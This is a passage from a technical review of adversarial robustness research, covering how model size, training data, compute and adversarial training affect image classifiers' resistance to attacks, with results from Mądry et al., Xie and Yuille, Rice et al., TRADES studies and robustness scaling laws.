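*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) separates the effects of capacity and training more cleanly. It studies a simplified form of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with linear attention. The model receives labeled examples of a new task in its input and then has to classify one more point without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. The attacker alters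 only that final point, not the labeled examples.

In each task, the two classes are Gaussian clouds centered on opposite sides of the origin. All tasks share the same mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, but a random rotation $U$ gives each task its own orientation. The most robust classifier possible for a task is linear, with weights

$$w = U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu .$$

Here $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and increases with the attack radius; it is not the noise level from the regression setup. Raising $\tau$ shifts weight away from features that are reliable but weak, because a small change can cancel them.

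For example, suppose the first feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 1 and 10, and the classifier misclassifies 8% of inputs. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.51 raises the error to 99%, mostly by pushing on the second feature. Against this attack, $\tau$ is 1 and the best weights are about 0.5 and 0.1. These weights lower the error under attack to 31% but raise the error on clean inputs to 15%. "Optimal" robustness here means the best the data allow, which can still be poor.

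A deeper transformer has more capacity because each layer lets it use one more power of $\Sigma$. With $L$ layers, its weights can combine $\mu, \Sigma\mu, \dots, \Sigma^{L-1}\mu$. Let $r$ be the number of distinct variances among the directions in which $\mu$ has a component. Kumano proved that $L \ge r$ layers are enough for a single transformer to approach the best robust error on every task as the number of labeled examples grows.

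Whether training finds such a transformer depends on the objective. If pretraining minimizes the loss on attacked points, the excess over the best robust error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N$$

for $T$ pretraining tasks with $N$ labeled examples each. If pretraining uses clean points, a fixed excess remains even when both $T$ and $N$ are infinite and the model is deep enough. Neither more capacity nor more clean data removes it, because the clean objective has a different optimum. The exception is $r = 1$, for instance when all variances are equal. Then $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$ points in the same direction for every $\tau$, and standard pretraining is optimal against attacks as well.

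The theorems assume that training finds the optimal parameters. Kumano proved convergence under gradient flow only for two layers and $r \le 2$, with only one weight matrix trained. Simulations with 100 dimensions and $r = 10$ supported the wider claim. Under adversarial pretraining, the error fell with depth and essentially reached the optimum at ten layers, while a ten-layer model with standard pretraining stayed far from it. Two layers came close to the optimum, so the depth condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

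Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention to distinguish pairs of image classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, standard pretraining gave 78.0% accuracy on clean images and 23.8% under attack, while adversarial pretraining gave 74.6% and 62.4%. Since both models had the same architecture, the difference in robust accuracy came from the training.

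## Experiments on the size of image classifiers

The theorems on training describe simplified models, but experiments can vary the size of a real classifier while keeping the data and training method the same. Most later work builds on the study by Mądry and colleagues, who trained networks of different sizes in three ways: on ordinary images, on images altered by the one-step attack, and on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack.

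For MNIST they began with a tiny convolutional network and doubled its size four times. The smallest had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in a fully connected layer. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 they compared only two networks, a standard ResNet (a common deep convolutional design) and a version with layers ten times as wide, under the 8/255 limit. The wide one has roughly a hundred times as many parameters, because the size of a convolutional layer depends on its input channels times its output channels. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10:

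| Training images | Network | Clean | One-step attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| One-step attack | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD attack | standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD attack | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

### Larger networks under ordinary training

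Mądry and colleagues reported that capacity alone helps against one-step attacks, where the wide network gained about five points of accuracy. The gain was larger when the attacker was limited to smaller perturbations. Increasing the number of parameters a hundredfold raised accuracy against PGD from 0.8% to 3.5%, while PGD training raised it to 43.7% in the standard network.

The contrast is even larger on MNIST. After ordinary training, the largest network classified 99.2% of clean images correctly but 6.4% under the one-step attack. After PGD training, a network of the same size classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack tested, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

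Even the small gain from size may partly reflect weak attacks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) repeated the comparison with networks of several widths and added Carlini and Wagner's attack, which treats the search for an adversarial example as a separate optimization problem. Wider networks did better against the simpler gradient attacks but worse against this one. The paper attributes this to larger networks having smaller gradients. When a network is very confident, its loss is almost flat around the image, so an attack that follows the loss gets little information from it, even if an input with a different label is close by.

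Larger networks were also harder to fool with adversarial examples computed on a different network. Mądry and colleagues found that the gradients of the two networks became less alike as capacity grew, so a change to an image that fooled one network was less likely to fool the other. This helps only against attackers who cannot access the model.

### Larger networks under adversarial training

The networks trained on one-step attacks did better on attacked images than on clean ones. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute its pattern, and it produces such a narrow range of patterns that the network can learn to recognize them. The wide network learned this shortcut better than the standard one, but both scored zero against PGD, so extra capacity did not help when the training attack was too weak.

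PGD training gave real robustness, but the extra parameters added only 2.1 points of accuracy on attacked test images. They made a much larger difference on attacked training images, where the average loss fell from 1.11 to 0.022. This means the typical probability given to the correct label rose from about 33% to 98%. The wide network had therefore fitted nearly all the attacked training images but still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images, so size was not sufficient for robust generalization in this experiment.

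The 2.1-point gain also came entirely from better ordinary accuracy. The wide network classified more images correctly before the attack, but the attack succeeded on a slightly larger share of them, about 48% compared with about 45% for the standard network.

On MNIST, the smallest networks could learn to classify accurately with ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. A network that assigns probability 1/10 to each of the ten digits has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ whatever the attacker does. If a small network cannot separate the digits robustly, its loss under attack can easily exceed 2.3, in which case ignoring the image gives a lower loss.

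Later work showed that this collapse depends on the training objective as well as on size. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) trained MNIST networks of similar design with a modified form of adversarial training. Only the smallest network, with one filter in its first layer and two in its second, collapsed, and only at one setting of the method. Networks the size of the smallest one in the 2017 study did not collapse. Avoiding collapse is much easier than being robust, but the result shows that a failed training run does not prove that a network is too small.

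### More layers on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, varied depth instead of width. They started from ResNet-152, which has 152 layers, and used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The attacker could change pixel values by up to 16/255 and had to make the network output a randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing just any mistake, so the results are not directly comparable with those on CIFAR-10. The attack took 30 steps in training and 2,000 in testing.

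Increasing depth from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 percentage points, from about 42%. The same increase raised accuracy by only 0.5 points for networks trained and tested on clean images. Clean accuracy leveled off at around 200 layers, while accuracy under attack was still rising at 638 layers, the deepest network trained.

Xie and Yuille interpret this as underfitting. A 152-layer network already has enough capacity for clean images, so adding layers helps little. Attacked images are harder to fit because the attack keeps adapting to the network during training, so by their account the same network is still too shallow for adversarial training.

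ResNet-152 reached only 20.9% accuracy under attack when trained on clean and attacked images together, compared with 39.2% when trained on attacked images alone. The main cause was batch normalization, which rescales each feature by its average and spread over a batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different averages and spreads, and normalizing them separately raised accuracy to 38.3% with clean images still in the training data. The researchers had suspected that the network lacked the capacity to represent both kinds of image, but this change gained over 17 points with almost no change in size, far more than the 2.4 points gained by more than doubling the depth.

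A direct test of underfitting would measure robust accuracy on the training images. If ResNet-152 underfits, this accuracy should be low, and it should be higher for deeper networks. Xie and Yuille report gains on test images, which could also come from better generalization. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues clearly did not underfit on CIFAR-10. Underfitting is more plausible in Xie and Yuille's experiments, though it has not been established, because ImageNet has over a million training images and the attacker was allowed perturbations twice as large.

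Depth did not remove the need for adversarial training. Xie and Yuille kept the filters of a network trained on clean images and refitted only its normalization on attacked images. The network's accuracy against a 2,000-step attack was 0%. When they instead kept the filters from adversarial training and refitted the normalization on clean images, accuracy on clean images was 73%, compared with 78.9% for ordinary training.

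### Robust overfitting

Large adversarially trained networks can also overfit. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that prolonged adversarial training can make a network less robust on test images, whereas ordinary training can usually continue safely long after a network has fitted its training data. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the network kept improving on attacked training images. They called this robust overfitting.

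Stopping training at the right time raised robust accuracy by 8.2 points, about four times as much as a hundredfold increase in parameters had in the 2017 results. It also accounted for most of the progress that researchers had credited to better algorithms. Plain PGD training with early stopping matched the 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES, the best-known of these algorithms.

Robust overfitting also occurs on ImageNet. When Rice and co-authors continued training a publicly released robust model, its accuracy under attacks limited to 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Underfitting therefore cannot fully explain low robust accuracy on ImageNet. However, Xie and Yuille used a limit four times as large, and the severity of robust overfitting can depend on the limit. On CIFAR-10, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found only mild robust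 overfitting at 2/255 and a more severe form at larger limits.

Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 to test whether smaller networks avoid overfitting. At every width, robust accuracy peaked during training and was lower by the end, but wider networks reached a higher peak. Greater width therefore improved robust generalization in these experiments, while longer training hurt it, even though both increase a model's ability to fit its data.

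The accuracy at the end of training followed a less regular pattern called double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as size increases. Hassani and Javanmard's formula for random-feature models has a similar peak. But increasing size does not always cause the rise. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found double descent in networks with ReLU activations but not in networks with SiLU, a smoother function.

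Extra data raised robust accuracy more than extra width did. With early stopping, a ResNet-18 reached 53.3%, and the much larger Wide ResNet reached 56.8%. Adding 500,000 automatically labeled images brought the ResNet-18 to 59.8% at its best point in training. These figures use the test set to choose the stopping point, which could inflate them, but choosing it with 1,000 held-out training images lowered the ResNet-18's robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

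### Width, accuracy and stability

A network can gain robust accuracy by classifying more images correctly or by changing its predictions less often under attack. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measured the two separately. It defined perturbation stability as the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same under every allowed change, whether or not that label is correct. An input counts toward robust accuracy if its predicted label is both correct and stable.

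They wrote the training objective as

$$\text{loss on clean images} + \lambda \times \text{increase in loss under attack}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the clean loss cancels and only the loss on attacked images is left, which is the usual adversarial training objective. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on stability. TRADES has the same form, but its second term measures how far the attack moves the predicted probabilities. In the original TRADES experiments, $\lambda = 6$ was chosen on a small network and then reused for wider ones.

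The table gives results for TRADES on CIFAR-10 with 34-layer networks of three widths, first with $\lambda = 6$ and then with the best value for each width:

| Width | $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
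| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

With $\lambda$ fixed at 6, stability fell as width increased, and the widest network was no more robust than the middle one. With the best $\lambda$ for each width, stability was about 72% in all three networks, and robust accuracy rose with width. Increasing the width from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 7.6 points, but doubling the width to 10 added only 0.8.

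Wu, Chen and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to attack when $\lambda$ stays the same, but their TRADES results seem to support a weaker conclusion. Subtracting robust accuracy from stability gives the share of inputs on which the network is stable but wrong. At $\lambda = 6$, that share fell from 21.5% at width 1 to 13.1% at width 10. Stability dropped because the wide network made fewer stable mistakes, which does not hurt the defender. Attacks succeeded on about the same share of correctly classified images, 37% for the narrow network and 36% for the wide one.

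The concern is better founded for standard adversarial training. At $\lambda = 1$, the attack success rate rose from 38% at width 1 to 41% at width 10, and it also rose with width in the networks of Mądry and colleagues. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 increased the widest network's robust accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8%.

To explain the loss of stability, they turned to the local Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest slope of the loss within the attacker's reach of an input. It limits how much an attack can raise the loss. For a fully connected ReLU network with $H$ layers of $m$ neurons whose weights stay close to their random starting values, they proved that

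$$L \le C\sqrt{mH}$$

for some constant $C$. The bound grows by a factor of about 3.2 when the width grows tenfold. Since it is an upper bound, it permits wide networks to be steeper but does not show that they are. It also requires the attack radius to be very small, less than a constant divided by $H^6(\log m)^3$. The measurements are more convincing. During TRADES training on CIFAR-10, the largest gradient found over the ten attack steps was generally higher in wider networks.

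This is consistent with the law of robustness, which limits how smooth any network of a given size can be while fitting noisy data. A large network may be able to fit the data smoothly, but a particular training objective can still lead to a steeper solution. Increasing $\lambda$ makes that objective favor flatter solutions.

Searching for the best $\lambda$ takes a lot of computation for wide networks, so Wu, Chen and colleagues proposed Width Adjusted Regularization. They first find a good $\lambda$ on a thin network and record the ratio between the two terms of the loss at the end of training. While a wide network trains, the method raises or lowers $\lambda$ to keep that ratio the same. For width 10, it settled on $\lambda = 16.4$ and reached a robust accuracy of 56.5%, as good as the result of a manual search that took almost four times as much computation. Under AutoAttack, a stronger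 combination of four attacks, robust accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES model.

These results make earlier comparisons of size hard to interpret. If researchers tune a method on a small network and reuse its settings on a large one, they may underestimate what the large one can do. Comparisons can also underestimate small networks, which may need a different way of training. *GRAPE* (2026) begins adversarial training with a small set of parameters and gradually adds more, aiming for a compact network that is more robust than others with the same computation budget. It cites earlier work in which more parameters did not always help and a smaller final stage sometimes improved robustness. However, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that, under the same adversarial training, large and carefully designed networks typically reach substantially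 higher robust accuracy than compact ones. Researchers have since fitted scaling laws to this advantage instead of comparing two or three sizes.

### Thirty-six released models

A more recent study seems to show a large benefit from size without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 released vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Their training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The average attack success rate followed the line

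$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 141.2 - 13.4\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the rate by 13.4 points, so the line predicts 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion.

Larger models are usually trained on more data as well. Size and amount of data had a correlation of 0.59 in this sample, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together. The effect of size was then 12.5 points per tenfold increase, while the effect of data shrank from 3.2 points to 0.5. This fit does not isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in design, training method and data quality. Four CLIP models, each with about 428 million parameters, had success rates between 18.5% and 27.1%, although they differed mainly in their training images. That spread is almost two thirds of the difference that the fitted line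 predicts for a tenfold change in size.

The word "attack" in this study covers six kinds of altered image:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles and similar shapes laid over the image
- grids of polygons laid over the image
- objects cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- common corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects
- paintings, sketches, embroidery and other artistic versions of the objects

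Some of these changes are large, but people can still recognize the objects. Six participants averaged above 93% accuracy at every level of opacity in a test with the strongest polygon mask. The color shifts are random, and the other tests apply the same procedures or ready-made images to every model, so nobody searches for the alteration that will fool a particular model. Zimmerli and colleagues call the tests black-box, but the attacker does not even use the model's outputs to improve the attack.

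Training on altered images could replace size in these tests too. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, on a dataset in which half the images had a lighter and simpler polygon mask. This raised its accuracy on an easy ten-class task with the strongest mask from 26% to 87%. A model from DINOv2, the family that did best overall, also scored 87% without such training, but it had more than three times as many parameters. The fine-tuned network was also robust to masks with other shapes and opacities, but not to masks with new colors.

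### Average-case and worst-case robustness

The 36-model study measures average-case robustness, or how often a model fails on alterations drawn from a fixed set. Robust accuracy measures the worst case, in which a single harmful change within the limit is enough for the attacker to win. In symbols, with $T$ an alteration drawn from the fixed set and $S$ the set of changes the attacker may make, the two failure rates are

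$$\Pr_{x,\,T}\big[f(T(x)) \ne y\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x}\big[\text{some } \delta \in S \text{ gives } f(x+\delta)\ne y\big].$$

If a small model errs on 1% of the allowed changes to each image and a larger model errs on 0.01%, the larger model fails a hundred times less often under random changes, but both fail on every image against an attacker who can find the changes that cause errors.

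In the linear model behind the panda example, the worst change to an image shifts the output in proportion to the number of inputs, $n$. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel and the shift grows only with $\sqrt n$. For 150,000 pixel values, the worst change is almost 400 times as effective as a typical random one. A model could therefore become far more resistant to random noise and still have no protection against a pattern chosen to fool it.

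Even within the study's fixed tests, a model can fail far more often under one attack than on average. The attacks had an average success rate of 24% against one of the CLIP models, but the most opaque circles fooled it on 88% of the images it had classified correctly. An attacker who knew this would use the circles every time. Zimmerli and colleagues write that future work should check whether their trends hold under gradient-based attacks.

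*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) reports such attacks on models from the same families. Changes of at most 3/255 per pixel value reduced the smallest DINOv2 model's accuracy on a set of everyday photographs from 94.9% to 0%. The paper also reports attacks on a version of PaliGemma, the largest model in the 36-model study, which combines an image encoder with a language model. These attacks aimed only to distort the encoder's output, without regard to any particular question, but the strongest still reduced accuracy on open-ended questions about the images from 77% to 33%. The two models had different tasks, so the results don't show how robustness changes with size, but about three billion parameters did not make PaliGemma robust to changes this small.

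The strength of the attack's search matters as much as the choice between random and optimized changes. One ImageNet model that Xie and Yuille trained with an older method was 38.1% accurate against a ten-step attack but only 2.1% accurate against 2,000 steps. When Mądry and colleagues measured changes by Euclidean distance, their robust MNIST network also looked much safer than it was. Its first layer had learned to turn each pixel nearly black or white, which removes small changes but also hides the gradient that PGD uses. PGD found few adversarial examples even at distances where a person might no longer recognize the digit, while an attack that used only the network's decisions found many more. A trend with model size can therefore change with the attack, even if the limit on changes to the image stays the same.

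## Scaling laws for adversarially trained image classifiers

Comparing two or three networks can show that the larger one is more robust, but not how large a network would have to be to reach, for example, 90% robust accuracy. To estimate that, researchers fit a scaling law, which is a formula that relates a model's performance to its number of parameters, its training data or the computation used to train it. The simplest kind is a power law:

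$$y = C\,x^{\alpha}.$$

Taking logarithms gives the straight line $\log y = \log C + \alpha \log x$, so researchers can train many models, plot the results on logarithmic axes and measure the exponent $\alpha$ as the slope. A hundredfold increase in $x$ multiplies $y$ by ten if $\alpha = 0.5$, but by only about 1.05 if $\alpha = 0.01$. Researchers often fit the line to just the best run at each level of computation, because badly tuned runs would hide what that much computation can achieve. They can then extend the line to models that nobody has trained, though the estimate gets less reliable the further they extend it.

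### Robust accuracy and computation

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. All were WideResNets, the usual design for this task, with 36 to 266 million parameters. The researchers varied the loss function, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training, and trained some networks with a million extra synthetic images.

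They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Their runs covered about a hundredfold range of computation, which they divided into 19 bins. They kept the run with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each bin and found that accuracy grew as computation to the power 0.01.

At that rate, a network with 60% robust accuracy would reach 61.4% with ten times the computation and 62.8% with a hundred times. Reaching 70% would take about five million times as much. That figure is very uncertain because the exponent is rounded. If the true exponent were 0.015, the factor would be about 30,000, which is still impractical. Electricity use and carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to computation, with an exponent of 0.95.

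Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that extra computation helps much less in adversarial training than in standard training. This is plausible, but they trained no standard networks for comparison and relied on earlier reports of faster growth in standard training. Exponents for accuracy are also a poor way to compare the two, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If a standard network improved from 95% to 99% with a hundred times the computation, its exponent would be only 0.009, although it would make a fifth as many mistakes. Going from 60% to 62.8% with the same increase in computation would give a similar exponent but remove only 7% of the mistakes.

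Their attempt to reproduce an earlier result shows how much details other than scale matter. The original network had 63.6% robust accuracy, but their copy, trained with the same published settings, reached 59.9%. By their fitted trend, that 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

In a separate model trained to predict robust accuracy from a network's training settings, the most useful predictors were generated images, the loss function and the number of parameters. The loss function and weight averaging made a large difference for networks trained without generated images, but they mattered less when generated images were used, while the number of parameters mattered more. Networks trained with the extra images also gained more from additional computation, which suggests that many of the others had too little data.

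### Parameters, images and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues included data in their scaling law. They carried out 238 training runs, using over $10^{22}$ FLOPs. To fit the law, they trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images each. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they generated the images with diffusion models.

The study used seven sources of images. Five came from one diffusion model run with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 steps, and the other two came from different generators. The study measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and the seven sources ranged from 35.5 to 1.65. Each network saw almost every image only once, so more data meant new images rather than repeated ones.

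Their main formula for the loss on test images is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The fitted constants are $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$, $E = 0.48$, $\alpha = 0.24$ and $\beta = 0.23$. The first term is the loss due to limited size and the second is the loss due to limited data. The third is a floor that remains even with unlimited parameters and images, and it rises as image quality gets worse. They fitted the constants using four of the sources, and the formula also predicted the losses on two others accurately. They left out the source with the worst images, which this formula fits poorly.

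$L$ is a TRADES loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images. To convert it to robust accuracy, they fitted the line

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L .$$

These accuracies are for a 40-step attack and tend to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. The table gives the results of both formulas for a network with 100 million parameters trained on 100 million images from the best source, then with one thing changed at a time.

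| Parameters | Images | Image quality | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 million | best source | 0.75 | 69.5% |
| 1 billion | 100 million | best source | 0.72 | 72.1% |
| 100 million | 1 billion | best source | 0.71 | 72.9% |
| unlimited | 100 million | best source | 0.67 | 75.5% |
| 100 million | unlimited | best source | 0.64 | 77.7% |
| unlimited | unlimited | best source | 0.56 | 83.7% |
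| unlimited | unlimited | perfect | 0.48 | 89.8% |

Under this law, size is not sufficient even with adversarial training. With the same data, an infinitely large network would gain only six points over one with 100 million parameters and would still fail on about a quarter of the test images.

The smallest networks had higher losses than the formula predicted when they trained on many high-quality images, because they could not fit that much data. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore left out of the fit any runs that combined fewer than 100 million parameters, more than 10 million images and an FID below 10. Including these runs barely changed the constants, but the formula does not support the claim that a tiny network with enough data could match a large one.

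### Balancing size and data

The law can also show how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between size and data. For these networks, training takes about

$$\text{FLOPs} = 7822\,N D .$$

The usual estimate of training compute for language models is $6ND$. The multiplier on $ND$ is much larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image and adversarial training runs an attack at every step.

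With computation fixed, doubling the number of parameters $N$ halves the number of images $D$. Substituting $D = \text{FLOPs}/(7822N)$ into the formula and setting the derivative to zero gives the best $N$, which grows as computation to the power $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, or about 0.48 with the unrounded constants. The best $D$ grows with an exponent of 0.52. A hundredfold increase in computation should therefore be split about equally, making the network and the dataset each roughly ten times larger. Language-model researchers had found almost the same split in ordinary training.

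When the images are poor, the balance shifts from images toward parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a simpler method, based only on the best run at each level of computation. With the worst image source, it gave exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for images, because additional bad images help less than additional parameters.

The previous best CIFAR-10 model, with 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.7%, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network with 79 million parameters on more than three times as many images, and it reached 71.6%. The computation used for the older model's extra 188 million parameters would have been better used to train on more data.

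The gain of 0.9 points is modest, and some of it may come from better generated images. The formula gives a difference of less than half a point, because the loss changes slowly near the best size. A network half the best size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss. This is useful for anyone who has to run the model many times, because a smaller network uses less computation on each run.

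The result also shows where the law of robustness does not apply. The smaller network trained on over 300 million images with 3,072 pixel values each, so $nd$ is about $10^{12}$, more than ten thousand times its number of parameters. But a network that sees nearly every image only once probably does not fit the noise, so it can become more robust as $n$ grows, even though $nd$ exceeds its number of parameters by a growing margin.

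With a larger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 366 million parameters on 500 million images. Its accuracy was 93.7% on clean images and 73.7% under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous AutoAttack record. The scaling law had been fitted to runs with at most 100 million images, but it predicts about 74% for a network of this size, so it held up reasonably well over a fivefold increase in data.

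### The plateau near 90%

The formula gives a robust accuracy of about 90% with unlimited parameters and perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, and that a network would need roughly $10^{30}$ FLOPs to reach that level. This would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. The fitted constants imply that the best network for this much computation would have a few trillion parameters and train on tens of trillions of images.

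The largest runs used to fit the formula took only about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, so the estimate extends the trend by more than nine orders of magnitude. It is also extremely sensitive to the target, because the curve is almost flat near its limit. The formula gives these requirements, assuming perfect images:

| Target robust accuracy | FLOPs needed |
|---|---|
| 87% | $3 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 88% | $10^{28}$ |
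| 89% | $10^{31}$ |
| 90% | impossible |

The estimate of $10^{30}$ corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 89%, slightly below the human figure. Moving that target by one percentage point changes the estimate by a factor of 30 or more, so the exact number means little, but it does support the claim that scaling current methods to human level is impractical.

The height of the plateau is less sensitive, but it still depends on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula that describes the effect of image quality in more detail. Its loss floor is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the plateau at 87%. Both formulas include a floor as a separate term, so neither fit could have shown that there is no plateau. Their simplest method, a plain power law without a floor, gives a loss of 0.50, or a robust accuracy of about 88%, when extended to $10^{25}$ FLOPs on images from one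 good source. The other two methods give losses of 0.61 and 0.63, or about 80% and 79%. The methods agree within the range of the experiments but diverge well before human level, so the case for a plateau needs evidence beyond the fitted curves.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for that evidence in the images. Their best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Three people and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as low or high. The people then classified the unaltered versions.

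On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25% less than for the unaltered versions. If they had also been right on all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.5%. GPT-4 was right on 44% of the images the network got wrong, which gives 85.3% overall under the same assumption.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labeled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer fit their original labels. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, one attacked picture of a horse looked like a dog. Most of the other invalid images were too ambiguous to recognize. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the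 human estimate from 90.5% to 96.5%.

Part of the gap between today's networks and 100% robust accuracy comes from a flaw in the test. The 8/255 limit on pixel changes is meant to keep attacks from changing an image's correct label, but it sometimes fails on the small images used in the test. Attacks on robust networks are especially likely to change the correct label, because fooling such a network often requires adding visible features of another class. Earlier work had found that images made by attacking a robust network fool people more easily than images made by attacking an ordinary one.

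The human study is too small to establish that the ceiling is 90%. It had three participants, all from the research team. They misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered images, so perhaps a third of their errors on the attacked images had nothing to do with the attack. The estimate also assumes that they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, which raises it. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the result does not measure how well people would withstand an attack designed to fool them. The close match between 90.5% for people and 89.8% for the formula is probably partly luck, since reasonable changes to either method would move its figure by several points.

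The study also does not prove that higher robust accuracy is mathematically impossible. Yang and colleagues observed that the classes in real image datasets lie farther apart than such attacks can reach. Some function would therefore classify every test image correctly under attack, but it would have to label some pictures "horse" that people would call dogs. A ceiling near 90% makes sense for classifiers whose judgments resemble human ones, the kind researchers usually want.

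### Adversarial training on a billion images

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so the scaling laws fitted to them might not hold for ordinary photographs. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained much larger models for ImageNet with a method they call AdvXL. The models were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them the way a language model processes words.

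The method saves computation by training in two stages. A long first stage uses shrunken images and attacks of one or two steps, and a short second stage uses full-size images and three-step attacks. In a test with one of the smaller models, halving the width and height of the first-stage images cut computation by 75% and robust accuracy by only 2 points.

Web images come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore uses the text encoder from CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. The attacker alters an image to make it match the wrong caption, and the image model learns to match the altered image with the right one.

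The table shows results against a 20-step attack limited to 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. From smallest to largest, the models are ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H. The third column gives the number of images the model processed in the first stage, including repeats.

| Model | Data added to ImageNet | Images processed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
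| ViT-L | none | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | none | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With training on ImageNet alone (about 1.3 million images), going from ViT-L to ViT-H added 0.2 points of robust accuracy and more than tripled the computation. With ImageNet-21K (about 13 million images), the same change added 2.2 points. This fits the CIFAR-10 law, in which parameters and data have to grow together. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because ViT-H was trained against a slightly stronger attack in the first stage and, with ImageNet-21K, on smaller images.

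More varied data helped even when the amount of training stayed the same. ViT-L gained 1.4 points when ImageNet-21K replaced repeated passes through ImageNet, and another 2.2 when it then processed three times as many images. The last two rows change several things at once, so they show that scaling everything together works but not how much each change contributed.

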